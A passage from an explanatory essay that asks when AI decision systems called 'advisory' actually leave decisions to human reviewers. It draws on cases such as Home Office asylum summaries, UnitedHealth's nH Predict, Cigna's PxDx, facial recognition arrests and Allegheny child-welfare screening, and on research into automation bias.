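The Home Office concluded that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions, because reviewers found similar results in a sample from both groups. None of the 11 decision-makers interviewed after the second pilot felt that a summary had influenced them. But specialists had already removed the summaries they considered faulty, so the pilots could not show what decision-makers do when they receive a bad one. The interviews can't show this either, because decision-makers who don't know that a summary left out a fact can't report that the omission influenced them.

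The tool went into regular use in April 2026. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) described it as an aid and said decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Home Office specialists later checked 203 summaries. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed a first assessment, and 30 of the 56 examined at a second stage also failed. What counted as a failure is unclear, so these results may not be comparable with the 9% in the pilots.

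The Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. A random sample of 203 cases would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about six percentage points, but checking so few is a serious problem for the people whose summaries are wrong. If 22% is typical, about 15,000 of the 70,000 summaries would fail the first assessment, and the specialists would have caught fewer than 50 of them. The group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* adds that claimants do not learn that AI has summarised their case, so they have no reason to ask for a correction.

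A summary that omits a fact influences the decision if the fact mattered and the decision-maker didn't learn it some other way. Suppose a woman says on page 31 of her interview that one of the men who attacked her was a police officer. The summary describes the attackers only as a group of men, and the decision-maker refuses her claim on the grounds that she could have gone to the police.

If the decision-maker would have granted asylum after reading page 31, the omission decided the case. If they read the whole transcript and remembered the police officer, the omission made no difference. If they would have refused the claim anyway because they did not believe she came from the country she named, the omission changed the reasons for the refusal but not the result. It could still matter on appeal, where her lawyer might spend months contesting the wrong point.

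The requirement to read all the evidence is therefore an important safeguard, but it is in tension with the tool's purpose. If decision-makers spend 23 minutes less on a transcript, some of the saving may come from reading less of it. The explanation may be more innocent, since users said the summary served as a refresher and helped them see what the claim was about. The Home Office could find out which explanation is right by planting known omissions in test cases and recording how many decision-makers notice them.

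Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. A summary that gives the wrong nationality may clash with something the decision-maker remembers, but one that fails to mention a police officer still reads well. References to the transcript would help the decision-maker check what the summary says, but they wouldn't point to what it leaves out. The pilot version had no references, because its designers wanted to keep it simple.

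This is also why summarising differs from searching. A search tool that sends the decision-maker to page 31 leaves the claimant's words intact. Johari (2026) argues that a generative model instead reconstructs testimony, producing new text shaped by its training data and the wording of its instructions. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion*, written by barristers, similarly describes both asylum tools as filtering facts that decision-makers have a legal duty to consider.

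### Decisions split among several systems

Influence over a decision is harder to trace when a deployer divides the work among several models or agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Suppose a local council uses four agents to process claims for housing benefit. The first lists the claimant's income from bank statements, the second applies the eligibility rules, the third summarises the case, and the fourth drafts a letter. The first agent records a loan from the claimant's mother as earnings. The other three process that record correctly, so an official receives a clear summary and a letter refusing the claim.

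Each supplier could truthfully call its agent preparatory, even the supplier whose agent made the mistake. The official has full authority to reject the draft but would find no reason to in the summary. If each of the four agents handles 98% of cases correctly and their errors are independent, nearly 8% of cases will contain at least one error.

The effects of filters can accumulate in the same way. If three successive filters each pass 40% of the applicants they receive, only 64 out of 1,000 reach a recruiter. The last filter removes just 96 people, fewer than a tenth of the original pool, so its supplier could describe its role as minor.

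One argument for assessing the whole process is that the person affected receives one outcome, however many programs contributed to it. Tests of the separate parts can also miss mistakes that do damage only after a handover, as with the mother's loan. And if regulators looked at each part alone, a deployer could escape scrutiny by splitting one system into four, which is one reason the EU has a rule on combined systems.

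In a related legal argument, Binns and Veale point out that when a process mixes human and automated steps, it is often unclear where the decision takes place. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt suggests in a Jotwell review that their most significant objection may be to the law's focus on the final decision, which leaves out how earlier automation shapes the choices in front of the person who makes it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, traces the influence to an even earlier point, when a system defines what the decision is about, for example by turning a person's need into a predicted cost. That may be right, but almost every form and database defines something, so the boundary of "the whole" becomes very hard to draw.

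One objection is that many steps are clerical, and that assessing them all would waste effort and obscure the steps that matter. A program that converts files to another format or books an interview room shouldn't need the same scrutiny as one that scores applicants. According to Palmiotto, the European Commission has made this argument about software that assigns cases to staff. If the software assigns a case badly, an official receives one that doesn't suit their experience and passes it to a colleague.

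The UK used such software after Brexit, when millions of European residents applied to stay in the country. It sorted applications by complexity and gave the harder ones to more senior caseworkers. This sorting looks separable from the decision itself, unless some caseworkers refuse far more often than others, because then an applicant's chances depend on who gets their case.

The Home Office defended a very different tool in almost the same way. From 2015 to 2020, the tool sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials examined those at higher levels more closely. When campaigners challenged it in court, the Home Office said that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Yet Palmiotto reports that applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer for an answer. This alone doesn't prove that the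 tool caused the difference, since the applications may have differed in other ways. But the tool determined how hard officials looked for reasons to refuse, so it did more than the clerical work of allocating applications.

A practical test is what would happen if the step went wrong. If a program books the wrong room, someone notices and books another, and the applicant's case is unchanged. Reading a date of birth is just as clerical, but if the program misreads it, the applicant may lose a benefit without anyone noticing. Calling a task clerical is therefore a weak reason to exclude it. It makes more sense to start with the whole process and exclude a step once the deployer has shown that its mistakes either don't affect outcomes or are caught before they do harm.

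## What the label "advisory" claims, and when it is true

When a case does reach a reviewer in time, the organisation using the system has a serious argument for calling it advisory:

1. The reviewer may reach a different result from the system's output.
2. The reviewer has the evidence and the time to do so.
3. The reviewer pays no penalty for departing from the output.
4. The reviewer forms a judgement of their own.

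So the decision belongs to the reviewer, and the output is one source of information among several, like a colleague's opinion.

If all four statements are true, the conclusion follows, no matter how sophisticated the system is or how often the reviewer agrees with it. A judge who checks an expert's report and accepts every line has still decided the case. This is one reason a low override rate proves little by itself.

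Organisations tend to support only the statement about authority, which is the easiest to support because one sentence in a policy can grant that authority. Evidence, time and penalties depend on staffing, targets and screen design, and can change from month to month while the policy stays the same. Automation bias can undermine independent judgement even when all the other conditions are met, but those conditions are easier to check from outside.

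### Targets for nursing home stays

Older Americans can receive their public Medicare benefits through a private Medicare Advantage plan. UnitedHealth sells such plans, and its subsidiary naviHealth manages members' care after they leave hospital. The naviHealth tool nH Predict uses the experience of similar patients to make estimates, including how long someone will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation.

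According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't determine that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. The company says that only these directors refuse coverage, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. This goes further than the usual defence, which is that a doctor sees the prediction but is free to reject it. A spokesperson for Optum, another UnitedHealth business, gave a more conventional account in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, saying that the tool is "used as a guide" to the help a patient may need, and not for coverage decisions.

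But according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, which summarises a series by the health news site STAT, reporters found that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Managers pressed employees to keep almost exactly to the predictions or lose their jobs. For an average stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. An overall target leaves some room, since a short stay can offset a long one, but a coordinator who has let three patients stay an extra week has to make up those days by shortening other patients' stays.

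The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. UnitedHealth's filing is mainly about the physicians who sign refusals, but a target for length of stay also affects the coordinators, who can't refuse anything. UnitedHealth acknowledges in the filing that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews of a patient's stay, but adds that they set the schedule using their own clinical judgement. At each review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director.

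Suppose the tool predicts 17 days for a woman with a broken hip, and her coordinator schedules a review for day 16 instead of day 23. The coordinator has doubts and refers her case to a medical director, a physician who has never seen the prediction. The director reads her notes, finds that she no longer needs daily skilled care, and ends her coverage. The director made the decision, and it may have been correct. But the prediction helped determine when the question came up, and a coordinator with a target to meet had a reason to refer her instead of approving another week. An auditor who interviewed only the medical directors would miss the pressure on the coordinator.

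Denial rates are weaker evidence about nH Predict than they first appear. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, and its rate for skilled nursing homes rose ninefold, according to Healthcare Dive. Senator Blumenthal (2025), who led the inquiry, noted in a later letter to UnitedHealthcare that the insurers denied giving predictive technologies the final say over such refusals.

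Those figures cover prior authorisation, which is permission to enter a facility, whereas the 1% target concerned how long people stayed. UnitedHealth says its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorisation. It also says coordinators have not used the tool in those reviews since May 2023, which suggests that some did before. When naviHealth took over the reviews in July 2019, the insurer's members got new reviewers and a new tool at the same time, so we can't tell from the rise in denials which change mattered.

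The family of Gene Lokken and other patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and their lawsuit may eventually settle the question of penalties. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the patients argue that the company broke its contract, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

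The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) then required UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. It must also produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. The court did not decide whether the tool made coverage decisions. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and sets a trial-ready date of about December 2027. The allegation about penalties therefore rests on journalism for now, but the court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce the records that could confirm or refute it.

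### Cigna's batches of denials

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is much simpler than nH Predict. It is the American insurer Cigna's list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular diagnoses. When a claim doesn't match the list, software flags it and a doctor employed by Cigna signs the denial.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents described in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). At that speed, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials.

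Giving each claim one minute would have taken 5,000 hours, or roughly fifteen doctors working full time. Cigna's own figures suggest that it didn't do this because of the cost. An ordinary denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for cheap tests than to review them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, less than an ordinary review could cost, so the saving depended on doctors not opening the files.

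Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the claim that its doctors rejected claims without examining them was "incorrect", that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests, and that the reviews happen after patients have received treatment, so nobody loses it. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit by patients, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before they approved a denial.

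Even on Cigna's account, though, the doctors had little to add. The software had already compared the procedure and diagnosis codes with the policy. A doctor reviewing the same codes, even for longer, could catch a matching error but not learn why the patient's own doctor had ordered the test.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

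Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, defended it more directly. He said PxDx let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle". This is a respectable argument for letting a rule refuse claims automatically. A clear rule, applied to everyone, can be fairer than a tired doctor's judgement, and lower costs can benefit everyone who pays premiums. But the argument undercuts any claim that a physician made the decision, and Muney himself told reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx cases.

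Cigna may also have penalized medical directors for slowness. They received a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, says the company used review speed to set raises and bonuses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading*. Cigna replied that it did not use the scores to track individual doctors. The spreadsheet that reporters saw listed doctors by name with the number of cases each had handled, but it doesn't show how Cigna used those numbers.

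The patients' lawsuit is undecided. A judge dismissed their main claim for benefits in March 2025, partly because nothing in their plans prohibited a system like PxDx. Some of them may still argue that Cigna breached its duties as manager of their employers' health plans, and that it broke a California law requiring licensed physicians to determine medical necessity. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, after Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

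### When disagreeing takes more work

The extra work of disagreeing with a recommendation can be a penalty, even when no manager forbids or punishes disagreement. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes five minutes, an official who handles 60 recommendations a day and rejects one in five spends an hour a day on the rejections. A colleague who accepts everything goes home earlier or clears more cases.

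Privacy International, a British campaign group, sees this danger in Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a Home Office tool for immigration enforcement. The group obtained documents about the tool under freedom of information law and set out a complaint in *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025). It points out that, according to the documents, officials have less time to change their decision after accepting a recommendation than after rejecting one. It also asks what would stop officials with "punishing targets" and a backlog from simply accepting the tool's recommendations, since that is less work.

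This is an argument about incentives, not evidence of what officials did. Without records of how often officials accepted recommendations and how much they read first, nobody outside the Home Office can tell whether they were rubber-stamping them.

It also matters what an official agrees to by accepting a recommendation. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office that IPIC applies rules to immigration records and recommends which action staff could consider next, which saves them from searching for the next case. On that description, accepting a recommendation might mean only opening a file. Computer Weekly describes the tool as recommending whether to deport people, which is far closer to a consequential decision. Which description fits better depends on what happens after the official responds. The design makes one answer easier to give than the other, which does limited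 harm if a caseworker then examines the person's circumstances afresh. But if the next step follows more or less automatically, the official's answer decides the case, and the design can affect the outcome.

Poland's profiling of unemployed people shows how rules can have a similar effect. From 2014, job centres gave every unemployed person a computer-based interview, and an algorithm used their score to place them in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Profile I held 2% of unemployed people, profile II 65% and profile III 33%, according to HIIG, a German research institute for internet and society.

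The clerk who conducted the interview met the person face to face and so had good evidence that the algorithm lacked. But that evidence had little chance of affecting the result, because the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. In many cases the profile was a barrier to specific kinds of help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded many people from employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. A clerk's reluctance to change a profile therefore mattered more than it would have if someone else could have corrected it later.

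Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that accepting the system's recommendations is a rational response to the job when time is scarce and managers reward output. An official who questions a recommendation loses time and may irritate a supervisor, while any benefit goes to a stranger. Telling staff to be more critical doesn't change these incentives, but reducing their caseload or making rejection as quick as acceptance might.

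### Leads that became arrests

Facial recognition software compares a picture, such as a still from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the faces that look most similar. Police guidance commonly treats a match as an investigative lead only. That rule is sensible because a match, like an anonymous tip, can be useful even if it is often wrong, provided that someone looks for independent evidence before making an arrest.

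Police often made arrests without checking facial recognition matches against other evidence. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) investigated how American police use these matches. Fifteen police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by the software without any other evidence, in breach of local standards, according to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025). In most cases officers failed to gather basic information such as alibis, and they ignored contrary evidence, even DNA. In its own summary, in Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, the Post wrote that police treated matches as evidence of guilt. Because the count covers departments, it doesn't show what share of matches led to such arrests, but it does show that the problem wasn't limited to one department.

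Some officers did try to confirm the software's match, but they used photo line-ups that were almost bound to confirm it. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* explains how such a line-up can go wrong. The software searches a large database for the person who looks most like the culprit, so even an innocent match is a close lookalike. Officers then place his photograph among others that resemble the culprit less, and the witness picks him. At least seven people have been wrongfully arrested after such line-ups. In another case, that of a Ms Williams, the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of the suspect's picture with the search result.

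Both checks mostly repeat the first piece of evidence instead of adding a second. Suppose a witness would pick the lookalike 80% of the time whether the lookalike was guilty or innocent. The identification then doesn't change the probability that the lookalike is guilty. Evidence is independent of an output only if it would probably have been different had the output been wrong. An alibi, a phone's location or a DNA test can meet that standard, but a resemblance can't, because resemblance is what the software searched for. Cigna's doctors had the same problem when they looked at the codes that the software had just compared.

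*Fortune* blames the institutions that misused the software, not the companies that built it. That seems fair, since nothing in the software prevented an officer from checking an alibi. But that doesn't settle how much the software influenced the officers, who had the authority to drop a lead but still acted on its output and very little else. A reviewer's access to evidence does not make a system advisory if the reviewer decides before collecting any.

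### Screeners who departed from wrong scores

The best-documented case in which the label was largely accurate comes from child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each call, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that displays a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely the county is to later place a child from the family outside the home, or to receive another call about one. If the placement score is 18 or higher, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

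Then a software fault made some database queries return zeros instead of the real values, so the tool displayed scores that were too high or too low, although most were close to the correct figure. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did up to December 2017. They left out calls the county was legally required to investigate.

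Staff screened in 66% of the calls that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of the calls it labelled mandatory by mistake. They did better when the tool understated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and only around 30% of the others. Later investigations supported these choices. In the same score range, the county provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with an understated score, compared with 15% of the rest.

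The workers did pay some attention to the tool. Calls that qualified for the mandatory label had a 58% chance of being investigated before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. Staff still screened in around 45% of calls overall, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it can afford, but their choices matched the scores more closely than before.

The results have limits. Staff still investigated more than half of the families whom the tool had wrongly labelled, and an unnecessary investigation is a serious intrusion. Outside the highest band, they treated overstated scores much like correct ones, so they were better at catching danger the tool had missed than at catching its false alarms. The recalculated score is also only a better estimate, and may itself be wrong about a child. The study can't show whether workers noticed that a particular score looked wrong or just judged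 the call on its facts, but this hardly matters for the label "advisory". If they judged the call on its facts and the score played only a modest part, the system was advisory in the plainest sense.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the arrangement worked. Staff heard what the caller said and could open the county's records themselves, so they saw the correct values even when the tool was using zeros. They had time to look, and they knew how to read the raw records because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool gave no explanation for its score. An explanation listing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the records. Because the study was a retrospective analysis of a real workplace and did not vary any of these conditions, it can't show how much each one contributed.

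The fault was also unusually easy to catch. If the county's records themselves had been wrong, the tool and the worker would both have relied on the same mistake, and the worker could have corrected it only with information from the call.

### Working conditions that make the label accurate

The most important condition is *independent evidence*, meaning facts about the case that the reviewer sees before deciding and that would look different if the output were wrong. Allegheny's screeners had such evidence in the call and the records. Without it, the other conditions matter little, because even a reviewer with unlimited time and complete freedom has no reason to disagree. Two similar photographs aren't enough, and neither are a diagnosis code and the policy that the software has already applied.

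A reviewer also needs enough *time* to read whatever could change the result, which may be one minute for a simple claim and an hour for an asylum interview. An organisation can check whether its reviewers will have that time before it buys a system. If 300,000 files need a minute each and the doctors have 100 hours between them, they can review at most 6,000 files.

*Disagreeing with the system* can be harder than agreeing with it, but not by much. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a call labelled mandatory, and they still closed about a third of such calls. Requiring approval therefore seems acceptable where supervisors do give it. A threat of dismissal makes disagreeing too hard, and so does a target that uses the system's own prediction as the standard for good work, since every justified departure then counts as a failure. The condition has to hold for everyone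 who handles the case before the reviewer does, including people like naviHealth's coordinators who can't refuse anything themselves.

*Authority* has to cover the departures from the system's output that matter. Spanish police can raise a VioGén-2 risk rating but not lower it, so the rating is closer to advice when it understates the risk to a woman than when it overstates that risk and a man faces measures as a result. Staff can change a Polish jobseeker's profile only with great difficulty, and a power like that is worth checking in practice before anyone relies on it.

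The label is true only when all of these conditions hold, because one can't make up for another. Extra time doesn't help someone who is missing the file, and the full file doesn't help someone who will lose their job for acting on it. The label can also be true for some cases and false for others in the same office, such as when a manager studies the "green" applicants but only glances at the "red" ones.

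A system can be acceptable even if its label is inaccurate. An insurer could reasonably tell its customers that software denies coverage for certain cheap tests under a published rule, and that a doctor will read the file of anyone who objects. Customers would then know that no doctor had looked yet, and more than 5% of them might appeal.

The label can also become inaccurate over time. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired after the tool arrived would behave like Allegheny's experienced ones. If they learn the job with the score already on the screen, the county could lose much of its protection against wrong scores simply because its experienced staff retire.

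## Automation bias: giving a system's output too much weight

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and to neglect other evidence. Because of it, reviewers who have the time, evidence and authority to disagree with a system may still follow it when it is wrong. This can turn the system's advice into a decision even in an office with no targets or penalties, and the reviewers may not notice.

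Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on output that is wrong. An *omission error* is failing to act because the system didn't flag a problem. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives an aviation example of each. In a 1992 simulation of an engine fire, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, 75% of these pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. A pilot flying on autopilot would make an omission error by letting the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because no alarm sounded, even though the altimeter showed the drift.

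Omission errors, like a filter's mistakes, don't show up in the override rate, because a nurse who waits for an alarm that never comes has no output to override.

Jovchevski and colleagues count either error as automation bias only if someone with the right expertise could have recognised contrary evidence with enough mental effort. Evidence that would take an unreasonable amount of work to reach doesn't count. By this definition, if Cigna's doctors really spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, their approvals of wrong denials were not automation bias. They had no chance to check, so training them to be more alert would have changed nothing.

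### Complacency, anchoring, justified reliance and algorithm aversion

Automation bias overlaps with *complacency*, in which people detect fewer malfunctions when a machine does a task than when they do it by hand. A complacent operator has stopped looking, while one with automation bias may either have stopped looking or see contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway.

*Anchoring* is the influence of the first piece of information a person receives on their later judgement. If a probation officer hears "35%" before estimating a suspect's risk, the estimate may end up near 35% whether the number came from software, a colleague or a misread page. A system's output can be an anchor, so one experiment often measures both anchoring and automation bias.

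Relying on a better judge is not a bias. Suppose a system is right in 95% of cases and a reviewer in 80%, and the reviewer can't tell which cases the system gets wrong. A reviewer who always follows the system will make fewer mistakes than one who ignores it. The remaining 5% will look like commission errors afterwards, even though following the system was the best policy. Jovchevski and colleagues accept this, and add that human intervention may be undesirable where a system is reliably and significantly better and people can't check its work.

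The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*. People who have seen an algorithm make an error often avoid or override it, even if it performs better than they do. An organisation that worries only about automation bias can easily push its staff into this mistake.

### What is wrong with deferring to a system

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the system's output without checking the evidence, from strong automation bias, in which a person follows the output despite having seen evidence against it. They regard the weak form as negligence, a familiar kind of fault. The strong form is harder to explain because the person has looked at the evidence. They describe it as *deference*, in which the person treats the system's judgement as more credible than their own simply because it comes from the system.

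Their first objection to deference is that it can undermine the reviewer's autonomy. They imagine a radiologist examining a lung nodule that a system has labelled benign. The radiologist knows that the nodule's irregular, spiky edges and the patient's history of heavy smoking are warning signs. The radiologist believes that more tests are needed but discharges the patient, assuming that the system must know better. This decision contradicts the radiologist's own belief, so it isn't fully self-governed.

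The paper acknowledges an obvious gap in this argument. A radiologist who is unsure, and sincerely trusts the system more, acts consistently. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that autonomy also requires the ability to revise one's beliefs. A reviewer may reasonably keep trusting a good system after one mistake, but not after repeatedly dropping correct judgements in favour of wrong outputs. They also argue that organisations can weaken a reviewer's sense of being entitled to decide, for example by demanding a long justification for every departure from the output.

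A stronger argument, at least for judging whether the label "advisory" is accurate, is that the person affected by a high-stakes decision is owed reasons that bear on their own case. "There was evidence that the output was wrong, but the system is usually reliable" is a reason to trust the system in general, but it doesn't address the evidence in this case. If the reviewer's job is to weigh the case, a reviewer who defers to the system has not done it.

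Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that a harmful error caused by deference to an AI system is morally more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the patient is no worse off than if the system had acted alone, and a radiologist who defers today may catch a different mistake tomorrow. But the hospital commits an added wrong if it tells patients that a doctor decides, because they then have less reason to ask for a second opinion.

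Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's reliability warrants, however unsure the reviewer feels. This is their reply to sceptics who might doubt that strong automation bias exists, since few people would knowingly follow advice they are certain is wrong, and someone who lacks confidence may be sensible to defer. Their example is a loan officer who knows that a credit model had little data on people with irregular freelance income, yet accepts its output for such an applicant because it has usually been right.

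In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, players studied a partner's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with that partner. Among players who had judged the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when they received advice to cooperate labelled "AI". Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

People sometimes defer to a machine even when they don't trust it much. In a Canadian survey that the paper mentions, many judges and lawyers did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. Better information about the tools' accuracy would not change this, since these users already doubted the tools.

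### Students with a faulty monitoring aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how a fallible computer aid affects people who can check it. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students completed eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone.

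Half of the students also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

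Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and lost about 6 on the 12 that it got wrong. If their reliance had stayed the same as the aid's error rate rose, it would have stopped being useful once it got roughly one event in five wrong. People can therefore lose part of a system's benefit to automation bias and still do better with the system than without it.

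The students followed an aid they knew to be fallible. Some researchers think people do this because they overestimate machines. Others, including Skitka and her colleagues, think people use the output as a shortcut to save the effort of looking for themselves. The experiment fits the shortcut explanation better, because the students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. They believed it announced only about 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

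The students were doing three things at once, but Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that also found automation bias in single tasks, including cancer detection and reading electrocardiograms. In another study they describe, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In simple scenarios, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no advice.

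### Pathologists and doctors with wrong advice

Professionals also follow wrong output, though the measured rate depends heavily on how researchers count. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells, and the patient may then get the wrong treatment.

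Each expert judged 20 images alone and judged them again two weeks later with an AI prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The predictions, including the errors, came from a working AI program. About half of them were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors, partly because some images differed from those used to train the program.

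With the AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. To measure automation bias, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. Those 38 are 7% of the 560 estimates, which is the study's rate of automation bias.

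The 7% figure understates the risk for an expert who starts out right and then sees a wrong prediction, because the 560 estimates include every case in which the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was already wrong. But some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI. People often give different answers when they judge the same image twice, and no group repeated the task unaided.

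Estimates got closer to the truth on average, but among the experts' switches to the AI's side of the 25% line, more did harm than good. Judging the AI by average error would therefore miss the harm to patients whose samples moved to the wrong side of the line.

Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 cases as strong automation bias because the experts had made a correct independent judgement and then gave it up. This is debatable because two weeks had passed, and an expert who sees a tissue image and a prediction together may never form a contrary view the second time. The data would also look the same if the experts had looked less carefully.

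The countdown did not make these reversals more common, but it raised the average error in such cases from 19 percentage points to 28. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of voice output in self-diagnosis, describes a related experiment in which time pressure had the opposite effect. When pathologists' own wrong estimate matched a wrong AI recommendation, the match reinforced their mistake, which is called *false confirmation*. Time pressure weakened this effect. False confirmation does not appear in an override rate, because the reviewer and the system agree from the start.

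*What's the Difference?* also cites evidence that wrong recommendations from a large language model can affect the diagnostic reasoning of medically trained users, even when they are familiar with AI. But *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors who consulted an AI diagnosed more accurately than doctors with conventional resources. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues found no significant improvement from access to the language model GPT-4, even though GPT-4 performed strongly on its own, which suggests that access to a good system doesn't ensure that doctors use it well.

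### Following a preference that isn't wrong

Most experiments on automation bias use questions with a correct answer. Many consequential decisions don't have one, and a system can influence those just as much.

Automation bias can be hard to detect in a single hiring decision, because several applicants may be suitable. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, describes an experiment in which people received recommendations from a racially biased AI. They chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. An inspector looking at any single AI-assisted choice would probably have found nothing wrong, since the chosen candidate was suitable. The bias shows only when someone compares many of these choices with the choices people make without AI.

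Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin made such a comparison for expert analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, used an AI coding agent to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it.

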